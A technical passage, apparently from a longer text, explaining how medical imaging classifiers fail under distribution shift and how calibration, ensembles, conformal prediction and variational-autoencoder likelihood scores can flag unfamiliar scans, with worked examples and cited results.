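All these calculations assume that the relation between image and label stays the same. This assumption fails when a shortcut, such as a marker on an X-ray film, stops accompanying the disease. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested how such shortcuts in the training data affect larger models.

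Sagawa and colleagues used two collections of photographs. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair, which was much more common among the women than the men. In Waterbirds, the task was to distinguish water birds from land birds, and most birds appeared in front of a matching background. The researchers divided each collection into four groups, such as blond men or water birds on land, and measured the highest error among the groups. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally. They also ran a simulation in which the misleading cue was easier to read than the true one and agreed with the label in 90% of the examples.

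| Error in the worst group | Best small model | Large models that fit all training examples |
|---|---|---|
| **CelebA** | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| **Waterbirds** | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| **Simulation** | 28.5% | About 55% |

The large models had a lower average error than the small ones, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model. Without the extra weight for rare groups, models of every size did poorly on the worst group. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a small network trained in the usual way would be safer.

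Sagawa and colleagues attribute the result to a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. In a set of 1,000 chest films, for example, a marker might agree with the diagnosis in 950, while the lungs alone determine it in only 800. A large network can fit all the films by using the marker and memorising 50 exceptions, or by using the lungs and memorising 200. Memorising 50 takes smaller weights, so training tends to produce a network that uses the marker. A small network can't memorise the 50 exceptions, and if they count for more in the training error, it has to use the lungs to keep that error low.

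Giving some training examples extra weight has little effect on a large network because it fits all the examples anyway. When a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, training converges on the same solution with or without the extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues proved that in an extreme case, with at least 2,000 typical examples for each exception, a sufficiently large linear model gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. Under similar conditions, a model without the capacity to memorise gets less than a quarter of that group wrong.

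The harm disappeared in the simulation when the researchers removed the misleading cue or made the groups equal in size. The largest models then did best on the worst group too. In the chest film example, a developer could keep all 50 exceptions and only 50 of the other films. A model that used the marker would then have to memorise 50 of the 100 films, while one that used the lungs would have to memorise about 20, so training would favour the lungs.

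This also worked on real photographs. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of 3.4% of the images had an error of 15.1% in the worst group and 11.1% on average. The best small model, trained on all the images, had errors of 25.6% and 11.3%. But balancing the data requires someone to know the misleading cue and label it in every training image. It also discards most of the images, which could be a serious problem for a rare disease.

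### Which parts of the claim survive

Fitting the training data exactly does not by itself make a model fragile under shift. Linear models that don't fit it exactly are also vulnerable, and linear models with far more parameters than an exact fit requires can be more robust than those with just enough. An exact fit also doesn't necessarily mean that a model interpolates between nearby training examples, because a model can fit every example and still follow a global rule.

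The fragility claim holds in some narrower cases. A model that can only just fit its data is likely to do badly on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A model that has fitted labelling errors can fail when new images vary strongly in ways the training images hardly did. And if a shortcut works for most training examples, a larger network may rely on it more than a small one, at least when training gives extra weight to the exceptions. A developer can't identify these conditions from the number of parameters alone, and has to examine the data and the likely shift as well.

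Elton's case for a warning light doesn't depend on double descent. The drops in performance that researchers have measured at unfamiliar hospitals are reason enough to want one. The theory of covariate shift suggests that the warning light should respond most strongly to changes in directions where the training scans barely vary, which a convex hull doesn't measure. Even then, it would have missed the failures in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, because the training data already included blond men and water birds on land.

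## Can a model report its own uncertainty?

Elton's second safeguard was to attach an uncertainty to every diagnosis. The cheapest way is to use the probabilities that a classifier already returns. The softmax function calculates them from the network's raw scores, or logits, z₁ to z_K, one for each label:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

The maximum softmax probability is the largest probability the model assigns to any class. If the logits are 4 for pneumonia and 1 for no pneumonia, it is e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 0.95. A system can warn whenever this value falls below a threshold, which takes no extra training and almost no computation.

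More elaborate scores have not reliably beaten the maximum softmax probability at catching ordinary mistakes. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many scores on everyday photographs. Simple probability-based scores were best at detecting misclassified images, while other kinds of score were usually best at detecting images from outside the training data. The paper also cites a medical imaging benchmark in which no score beat the maximum softmax probability across all the sources of failure tested.

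### Calibration and temperature

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it classifies about 80% of films correctly when its confidence is 0.8. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 films correctly with a confidence of 0.9, and 60 of another 100 with a confidence of 0.6. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05.

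*A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) credits Guo and colleagues with showing that modern deep networks are systematically overconfident, and with establishing a simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

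Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled validation images. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. With logits of 4 and 1, the larger probability is 0.82 at T = 2 and 0.998 at T = 0.5. The labels keep the same order of probability at any T, so the diagnosis stays the same.

The benefit of temperature scaling varies even on familiar data. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes an earlier study by the same researchers, in which the method cut the ECE of cervical cell classifiers by 85% to 95%. In *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (2026), it cut the ECE of two networks tested on retinal images by less than 20%.

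A temperature that suits one hospital may not suit another. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and applied them unchanged to MIMIC-CXR, which is from Boston. In all four cases tested, the ECE changed little compared with its statistical uncertainty, and not always in the same direction. But confidence in wrong predictions consistently rose, because the fitted temperatures were below 1, which makes every prediction more extreme. The ECE can miss this harm because it averages over all predictions, most of which may be correct.

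### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

A network's probabilities can become more extreme on unfamiliar scans. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As long as the same units stay active, the network is a linear function of its input.

Suppose we change an image x by moving it in a fixed direction d, so that the input becomes x + td, and let t grow. Beyond some distance, no unit switches on or off any more, and each logit is a linear function of t, zₖ = aₖt + bₖ. The logit with the largest slope aₖ then exceeds the others by a margin that grows linearly with t, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

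For example, take a model whose only input is brightness x. Its training images had values between 0 and 1, and its two logits differ by 4x − 2. At x = 1 the larger probability is 0.88. At x = 3, far outside the training range, it is 0.99995. Dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 slows this rise but doesn't stop it.

This argument concerns inputs extremely far from the training data. Pixel values have a limited range, and a scan from a new scanner may lie close to that data. Some networks also rescale their internal values for each image, so their outputs no longer follow the straight lines the argument assumes. High confidence on an unfamiliar scan is therefore possible but not inevitable.

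### Ambiguous images and missing training data

A probability near 0.5 can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. A film may not show enough to settle the diagnosis, and more training examples won't help. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in what the model has learned and may increase under distribution shift, according to *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*. A single network's probability doesn't distinguish the two, so researchers compare several predictions for the same image.

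A deep ensemble is a group of networks trained on the same images with different random starting weights. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network, which saves training time. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and Monte Carlo dropout continues this after training. Each prediction still takes several passes of the same image through the network, with different units switched off each time. Both methods average the M resulting probabilities into p̄.

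With two labels, the entropy of a probability p, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), measures total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual members estimates the aleatoric part, and the rest estimates the epistemic part:

disagreement = H(p̄) − [H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)] / M

Researchers also call this difference mutual information. The table works it out for an ensemble of four:

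| Probability of disease from each member | Total uncertainty | Average of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5** | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| **0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01** | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |
| **0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, on a scan from an unfamiliar scanner** | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

The average probability is 0.5 in the first two rows, so only the disagreement distinguishes an ambiguous image from one that the training data gave too little information to classify. In the last row both measures are close to zero, so a wrong diagnosis there would be a silent failure.

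Disagreement among an ensemble's members should reveal failures caused by underspecification at a new hospital, but it may miss those caused by a strong shortcut, because every member can learn the same shortcut.

Epistemic uncertainty can be very small on familiar images. *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) measured an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.307 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.024 on chest X-rays from the NIH. The paper concludes that cleaner labels would improve the model more than a new network design. Its ensemble had an ECE of 0.073, compared with 0.759 for its Monte Carlo dropout model. An error that large suggests a fault in that particular model, so it is weak evidence about dropout in general.

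### A thyroid ensemble on a second dataset

In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble's warnings on a second dataset. Thyroid nodules are lumps that doctors may sample with a fine needle to check for cancer. The researchers trained and calibrated five networks on TN5000, a public collection of ultrasound images. Their system referred an image to a radiologist if the networks disagreed strongly or the predicted probability was intermediate. Otherwise it recommended for or against a biopsy. They then applied the system unchanged to 614 images from another collection, TN3K.

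| | TN5000 | TN3K |
|---|---|---|
| **AUROC for cancer** | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| **ECE** | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| **Images with low enough disagreement** | 50% (by design) | 20.5% |
| **Biopsy recommendations that were for cancers** | 95% (target) | 76.6% |

Disagreement rose on the new images, as it should. In total, the system referred 83.7% of them to a radiologist. None of the six images for which it advised against a biopsy showed cancer, but 22 of its 94 biopsy recommendations were for benign nodules.

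The difference in cancer prevalence explains much of this shortfall. Cancers made up 71% of the TN5000 images and 38% of the TN3K images. By Bayes' rule, a system whose recommendations were 95% correct on TN5000 would be about 83% correct on TN3K even if it worked equally well on both. With only 94 recommendations, the remaining difference between 83% and the observed 76.6% could be due to chance.

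A looser disagreement threshold, which would let 80% of TN5000 images pass, reduced referrals to 63.0%, but only 62.4% of the 221 biopsy recommendations were for cancers, well below what prevalence alone would predict. The nodules were also marked differently in the two collections, which affected how the researchers cropped the images, so differences in scanners or patients may not explain all of the loss.

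Within TN5000, the maximum softmax probability identified errors better than disagreement did. Averaged over all thresholds, the error rate among accepted images was 3.1% with the maximum softmax probability and 4.5% with disagreement. One likely reason is that most errors on familiar data involve ambiguous images, and the disagreement formula subtracts that ambiguity. Averaging five networks helped little, since the corresponding error rate for single networks was 3.2%.

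### One score for a whole scan

A segmentation network returns probabilities for every voxel, so the same formulas produce a map of uncertainty across the scan. *Better than Average* (2026) points out that rejecting only parts of an image has limited practical benefit, because a specialist must still review the image. A warning system therefore usually needs to combine the voxels' uncertainties into one score for the whole scan.

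The simplest score is the average uncertainty over all voxels, but it depends heavily on the size of the organ. The exact edge of an outline is nearly always uncertain, and large organs have more edge voxels. In a scan of a million voxels, a good liver outline with 20,000 edge voxels at 0.5 bits each would average 0.01 bits. A doubtful tumour of 500 voxels at 1 bit each would average 0.0005 bits, so the good outline would appear 20 times as uncertain.

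Zenk and colleagues compared several alternatives on six collections of scans, including heart MRI from unfamiliar scanner manufacturers and prostate MRI and COVID-19 CT from unfamiliar hospitals. One method ignored the voxels near the edge, and another used only the small block of the scan with the highest uncertainty. A third trained a separate model to predict the Dice score from features of the uncertainty map.

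The best method overall calculated the Dice score between every pair of outlines from an ensemble and averaged the results, without using voxel uncertainties. A low average triggers a warning. The same calculation with Monte Carlo dropout was a close second. On the COVID-19 and kidney tumour scans, the outlines accepted by the ensemble method had an average Dice score more than 0.1 higher than those accepted from a single network using average voxel entropy. Average entropy was clearly better than random rejection only on the heart and prostate scans. The methods that trained a separate pooling model did well on most collections but failed badly on the prostate scans, possibly because there were only 26 scans for training.

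The pairwise score warns of errors when the networks make different ones. Some of the prostate scans showed a coil inside the rectum, which no training scan had. The networks outlined these scans badly and inconsistently, so the score was low. On one kidney scan from the same collection as the training data, the networks all outlined masses outside the kidneys and an extra kidney that wasn't there. Their outlines matched, so the score gave no warning.

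Another option is to average only over the region that the model has labelled. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025), in *Random forest-based out-of-distribution detection for robust lung cancer segmentation*, did this with a network that outlines lung tumours on CT. They tested whether the maximum softmax probability could distinguish lung cancer scans from four other kinds of scan:

| Unfamiliar scans | AUROC | FPR95 |
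|---|---|---|
| **Chest, pulmonary embolism** | 0.887 | 37% |
| **Chest, COVID-19** | 0.895 | 53% |
| **Abdomen, kidney cancer** | 0.967 | 12% |
| **Abdomen, healthy** | 0.973 | 14% |

Entropy gave similar results. For COVID-19, a threshold that sorted 95% of one group correctly got about half of the other group wrong. Abdominal scans were easier to sort, but a hospital could probably identify those from the examination record.

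Many researchers train each network in an ensemble on a different subset of the images, which changes what disagreement between the networks means. nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation program, trains five networks by cross-validation, each on a different 80% of the images. These networks can disagree because one was trained without a rare kind of case that the others had. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) found that seven of ten segmentation studies that claimed to use deep ensembles had used cross-validation instead.

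They then compared the two designs on pelvic MRI, abdominal CT and retinal photographs. Outlines were almost equally accurate, but true deep ensembles were better calibrated. On the retinal photographs, for example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 17.9 percentage points for true deep ensembles and 19.9 for the other design. True deep ensembles were also slightly better at detecting poor outlines. On unfamiliar cases, such as 95 photographs from another eye centre, neither design was consistently better. One of these tests had only four patients, so it could have missed a real difference.

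A model's uncertainty can also be low overall, even if it is higher where the model is less accurate. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2025), a network lost a lot of accuracy on images from another dataset. Its uncertainty was higher where it was less accurate, but both Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles gave low uncertainty for most pixels.

### Prediction sets with a guarantee

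None of these scores promises a particular error rate. Conformal prediction does, by returning a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In the "split" version, developers set aside labelled images that they did not use for training. Suppose there are 99 of these calibration images:

1. For each image, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label. A high score means a poor prediction.
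2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, include every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.3. A film with probabilities of 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.17 for no pneumonia gets the single label "pneumonia", while a film with 0.6 and 0.4 gets both.

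The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its score for the correct label is equally likely to take any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 (ties can only raise this chance). If it is, it is no higher than the threshold, and the set contains the correct label. This argument holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor model produces larger sets.

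The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image would not change their joint distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) explains that brain imaging studies across hospitals routinely violate this assumption because magnet strength, manufacturers' scan settings and patients differ. If a new scanner raises the scores so that 30% exceed the old threshold, coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) falls from 90% to 70%.

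The same idea works for measurements. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) describes it for brain tumour volumes. The model first predicts a range, and the calibration score is how far the true volume falls outside it. If the resulting threshold is 3 ml, a predicted range of 20 to 26 ml widens to 17 to 29 ml. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* instead builds a set for each pixel of a CT scan and maps the results.

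### Conformal coverage at another hospital

In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the guarantee on tissue patches from Camelyon17, the dataset on which the WILDS researchers had measured large losses of accuracy. They trained networks on three of its five medical centres and calibrated the prediction sets on 1,000 patches. Coverage matched the target on new patches from those centres but not on patches from the other two. It also missed the target when they kept the original centres and changed only the proportion of patches with tumour. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled patches from the new centres restored coverage.

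Even when coverage meets its target, it is an average over all patients. In an example from Mehrtens and colleagues, 95% of patients are white and 5% are black, so coverage of 92% for white patients and 62% for black patients still averages more than 90%. In their tests on skin lesions, the prediction sets met the overall target but contained the correct label too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

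Conformal sets are also less informative when there are only two diagnoses, because a set with both labels rules out neither. A system could reach 90% coverage by giving both labels for 90% of patients and a single wrong label for the other 10%.

Local recalibration has also worked for classifying white blood cells. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* used 1,000 images from an outside dataset for recalibration and another 1,000 for testing. Coverage was 90.2% for a target of 90% and 94.6% for a target of 95%. Prediction sets should grow when the model is less certain, and at the 95% target, 6.4% of the outside images received more than one label, compared with none of the original test images.

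Weighted conformal prediction aims to avoid collecting new labels. It gives more influence to calibration images that resemble those from the new hospital. Each image x has the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common such an image is at the new hospital. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the procedure. For a 90% target, the threshold is the smallest score at which the calibration images with that score or a lower one hold at least 90% of the total weight, counting the new image's own weight in the total. If all weights are equal, this is again the 90th smallest of 99 scores. If the calibration images each have a weight of 1 and the new image has a weight of 12, the calibration images hold only 99/111, or 89%, of the total. No threshold is then high enough, and the set includes every label.

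According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the guarantee assumes that the difference is a covariate shift and that every kind of image at the new hospital could also have occurred in the calibration data. A prevalence shift breaks the first assumption, because it changes p(y|x). The weights must also be correct, but in practice researchers have to estimate them. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* trains a classifier to distinguish old scans from new ones using the network's internal features. If there are equal numbers of old and new scans, a scan to which the classifier assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

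This becomes a problem when the old and new scans are easy to tell apart, as they were after the nearly harmless change of MRI scanner in Vasiliuk and colleagues' experiments. The classifier would then give every calibration scan a weight near zero, leaving almost no data for calculating a threshold.

Studies outside imaging suggest that weighting may not help much even when it is possible. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* moved a pancreatic tumour classifier from one group of patients to another. Coverage was 84.7% both with and without weights, against a target of 95%.

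Coverage doesn't always fall sharply at a new site. *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds* (2026) tested pathology models that predict a minimum survival time for cancer patients. The researchers calibrated the models on one collection and applied them to three types of cancer in another without recalibrating them. Estimated coverage was between 96% and 101% (the correction for incomplete follow-up can push estimates above 100%). For lung cancer, however, the typical predicted minimum was 54 days, compared with 120 days after local calibration, so the bounds were less useful even though they were still correct for nearly all patients.

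A severe failure can be invisible in the sets. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) applied models of kidney disease risk, which use patient records instead of images, to a second database. Coverage was between 22% and 25%, against a target of 90%. Two of the models still gave at least 99% of patients a single label, which looks like near certainty, but the label was wrong for about three quarters of them. The paper suggests using a fall in coverage as an alarm for distribution shift, but a hospital can measure coverage only after it knows the correct diagnoses.

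## How does a variational autoencoder flag an unfamiliar scan?

Softmax probabilities, ensembles and conformal sets all depend on the diagnostic model's output, so they can miss any feature of a scan that the model ignores. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) gives the extreme example of a classifier that uses only the first pixel of an image and is therefore confident about any image with a normal first pixel. A variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids this problem because it is a separate network that models the whole image. It can be trained on scans without diagnoses.

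### Encoder, code and decoder

A VAE has two halves. The encoder compresses a scan x to a code z, a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into a scan. For each number in the code, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Together these define a distribution q(z|x) over the codes that might describe the scan. At each training step, the software draws a code from this distribution, decodes it, compares the result with the original scan and adjusts both halves. Training maximises the average over all training scans of

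L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term, the expected reconstruction log-likelihood, is the logarithm of the probability that the decoder assigns to the original scan, averaged over codes drawn from q(z|x). If the decoder predicts each pixel's brightness with Gaussian noise of variance s², this term equals a constant minus the total squared error divided by 2s², so it rises as the reconstruction improves.

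The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the scan's distribution of codes lies from the prior p(z). The prior is usually a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each number in the code, which gives

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The KL term is zero when every μⱼ is 0 and every σⱼ is 1. A number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds about 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The term keeps the codes near the origin and makes them overlap, because otherwise the encoder could give each training scan its own remote and exact code.

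L(x) is also a lower bound on log p(x), where p(x) is the scan's likelihood, the probability density that the whole model assigns to it. Researchers approximate log p(x) with L(x) or with a tighter estimate that averages over several codes.

### From a score to an alarm

The alarm itself is simple:

1. Train the VAE on in-distribution (ID) scans.
2. Calculate a score for each of a set of held-out ID scans, such as −L(x), which is higher for less likely scans.
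3. Choose a threshold. With 1,000 held-out scans and a tolerance of 5% false alarms, it is the 950th score in ascending order.
4. Flag any new scan with a score above the threshold.

The scans in step 2 must be held out because a VAE can overfit, which would make the scores of its training scans too low. The threshold controls false alarms on familiar scans, but it doesn't determine how many unfamiliar scans the alarm catches. A developer with examples of unfamiliar scans could use them to choose the threshold and the VAE's settings. Such tuning may matter a lot. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) cites a comparison in which VAEs beat a simple nearest-neighbour method only when known outliers were available for tuning.

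### What each score responds to

Developers can flag an unfamiliar scan using the reconstruction error, the KL term, the whole objective or the distance between the scan's code and the training codes. To see how these differ, suppose each scan consists of two numbers, the brightness of the left and right lungs. In every training scan the two numbers are equal, and their average across the training scans is 5. An idealised VAE could then encode each scan as one number, its average brightness minus 5. The decoder would add 5 to this code and return the result for both lungs.

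| Scan (left, right) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Mean of code | Extra KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary (5, 5)** | (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **One lung brighter (3, 7)** | (5, 5) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Both lungs too bright (9, 9)** | (9, 9) | 0 | 4 | 8 nats |

Reconstruction error detects the scan with unequal lungs, which breaks a pattern that all the training scans share. It misses the overexposed scan, which follows the same pattern to an extreme. The KL term and the distance in code space detect the overexposed scan but miss the one with unequal lungs. The whole objective responds to both scans.

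In a real image, however, thousands of pixels contribute to the reconstruction term, so it can outweigh the KL term. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested whether it could detect handwritten digits. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while the KL term alone reached 0.87. The decoded digits were barely recognisable, but their total pixel error was about the same as for clothing.

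The KL term is not always a better score than the likelihood. With a VAE trained on digits, it detected upside-down digits with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.80 for the likelihood. In *Unsupervised Learning for Anomaly Detection in Medical Images*, Zimmerer developed VAE scores that go beyond reconstruction error but concluded that the methods were not reliable enough for real-world use.

### Foreign images with a higher likelihood

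Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained to give its training images a high likelihood can also give foreign images a high likelihood, rather than the low one we might expect. They trained Glow, a generative network that calculates the likelihood exactly, on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

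The results are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the log-likelihood of the house numbers was about 3,300 bits higher on average. VAEs and PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image one pixel at a time, also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. But a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher likelihood.

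Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the pixel values. House numbers have roughly the same average brightness as the photographs but vary less around it, so they "sit inside" the photographs' distribution. Shrinking the pixel values of any image towards mid-grey also raised its likelihood, and images of a single colour scored highest. Their mathematical analysis is approximate and covers only a restricted form of Glow. But if the same holds for medical images, a model could score a washed-out scan as more normal than a good one.

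Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to image simplicity. When they averaged images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, the images became simpler without resembling the training photographs, and their likelihood rose. Across 12 image collections, the likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 had a correlation below −0.9 with the size of the losslessly compressed image file. Ranking images by compressed file size would therefore detect foreign images about as well as ranking them by likelihood. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports a similarly strong effect in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise.

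Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that empty or repetitive background, which may fill much of an image, can dominate the total likelihood even though it carries little information about the subject. They found a similar problem in bacterial DNA sequences. The likelihood depended heavily on the overall share of the letters G and C, and distinguished unknown bacteria from known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

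### Why the most likely point never occurs

Even a perfect model of the training data could give a foreign image a higher likelihood than any training image. Take 10,000 independent numbers, each from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-density of a point x is

log p(x) = −(10,000/2) log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared numbers. It is highest when every number is 0. In a typical sample the squares average 1, so ‖x‖² is about 10,000 and the log-density is about 5,000 nats lower.

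Yet samples practically never fall near the all-zero point. Their distance from the origin is about √10,000 = 100, and nearly always between 97 and 103. The density is highest at the centre, but the region around it has a tiny volume compared with the shell at distance 100. A biased coin shows the same effect. If it lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 10,000 flips is all heads, but practically every real sequence contains about 6,000 heads.

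The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that images of house numbers resemble the all-zero point. The model trained on photographs assigns them a high density but never generates anything like them.

### Testing for typicality

If foreign images can score too high as well as too low, a detector should flag both. The typicality test by Nalisnick and colleagues does this for a batch of M images:

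1. Average −log p(x) over the training images. This estimates the model's entropy H, the value expected for a typical image.
2. Draw many batches of M images from held-out ID data, and calculate how far each batch's average −log p(x) lies from H.
3. Set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fall below it.
4. Flag a new batch if its distance from H exceeds the threshold.

In the Gaussian example, the all-zero point is 5,000 nats from H, while the standard deviation for real samples is about 71 nats, so the test would flag it.

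Real images are harder for the test. With a VAE trained on images of clothing, it flagged 37% of batches of two handwritten digits and 94% of batches of ten, while wrongly flagging 3% to 4% of clothing batches. The test therefore seems better suited to detecting drift in a stream of scans than to checking a single patient's scan.

Larger batches don't always help. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on photographs of faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR photographs peaked at nearly the same value. Even with batches of 200, the CIFAR photographs were closer to H than new faces were, so no threshold on this distance could have flagged them without also flagging the faces.

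### Removing background and simplicity

A likelihood ratio compares the main model with a second model that captures only the background. Ren and colleagues train the second model on copies of the training images in which they have replaced pixels at random, typically 10% to 20% of them. This destroys most of the detail but preserves general properties such as large dark areas. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

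where p₀ is the background model, and a low score suggests a foreign image. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels. The table shows this with invented log-likelihoods for two chest films, the second of which has a larger empty margin:

| | Background | Anatomy | Total | Total under background model | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar film** | −1,000 | −200 | −1,200 | −1,320 | 120 |
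| **Foreign film** | −800 | −300 | −1,100 | −1,110 | 10 |

The foreign film has the higher total likelihood but the lower ratio. The method depends on a suitable amount of random replacement, which Ren and colleagues choose using a separate set of real or simulated foreign images.

Serrà and colleagues instead use an ordinary image compressor as the second model. Their score is S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − C(x), where C(x) is the compressed file size in bits and both terms are divided by the number of values in the image. A simple foreign image has a high likelihood, but it also compresses to a very small file, so S(x) can still be high. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the score raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950. For CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other objects, the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736.

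### Likelihood regret

Both corrections were developed for networks that model every pixel closely, such as Glow and PixelCNN. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, found that they worked much less well on VAEs, whose short codes leave out detail and whose likelihoods differ less between familiar and foreign images. They proposed a score that makes use of the encoder:

1. Estimate the log-likelihood of the new image with the trained VAE.
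2. Keep the decoder fixed and refit the encoder to this one image, using gradient steps that increase L(x).
3. Estimate the log-likelihood again with the refitted encoder.
4. Subtract the first estimate from the second. The difference is the likelihood regret.

For a familiar image, the trained encoder should already return a nearly ideal distribution of codes, so refitting raises the likelihood only slightly. For an unfamiliar image, the encoder's initial distribution is often poor, so refitting raises the likelihood more. A simple image can have a high likelihood both before and after refitting, but subtracting one from the other removes much of this advantage.

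The decoder has to stay fixed because a VAE with both halves free can adapt to almost any single image. When Xiao and colleagues refitted both halves, the AUROC for house numbers fell from 0.875 to 0.195. They compared the scores on a VAE trained on CIFAR-10:

| Foreign images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compression score | Distance in code space | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
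| **House numbers** | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| **Handwritten digits** | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| **Faces** | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| **Scenes** | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| **Random noise** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| **Single colour** | 0.26 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.97 |

Likelihood regret is the only score in the table that clearly beats chance in every row. The compression score fails on noise because its subtraction overcorrects. Noise compresses very badly, but the VAE's likelihood for noise is only moderately lower than for photographs.

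Even likelihood regret ranks about three in ten pairs wrongly for faces and scenes, which have textures similar to those of the training photographs. A scan from a new scanner also shares most of its texture with the training scans, so these two rows may be a better guide to near-OOD detection than the near-perfect results for digits and noise. Refitting took less than 0.3 seconds per image on average, but the images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and a three-dimensional scan would presumably take much longer.

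### Ensembles and Bayesian VAEs

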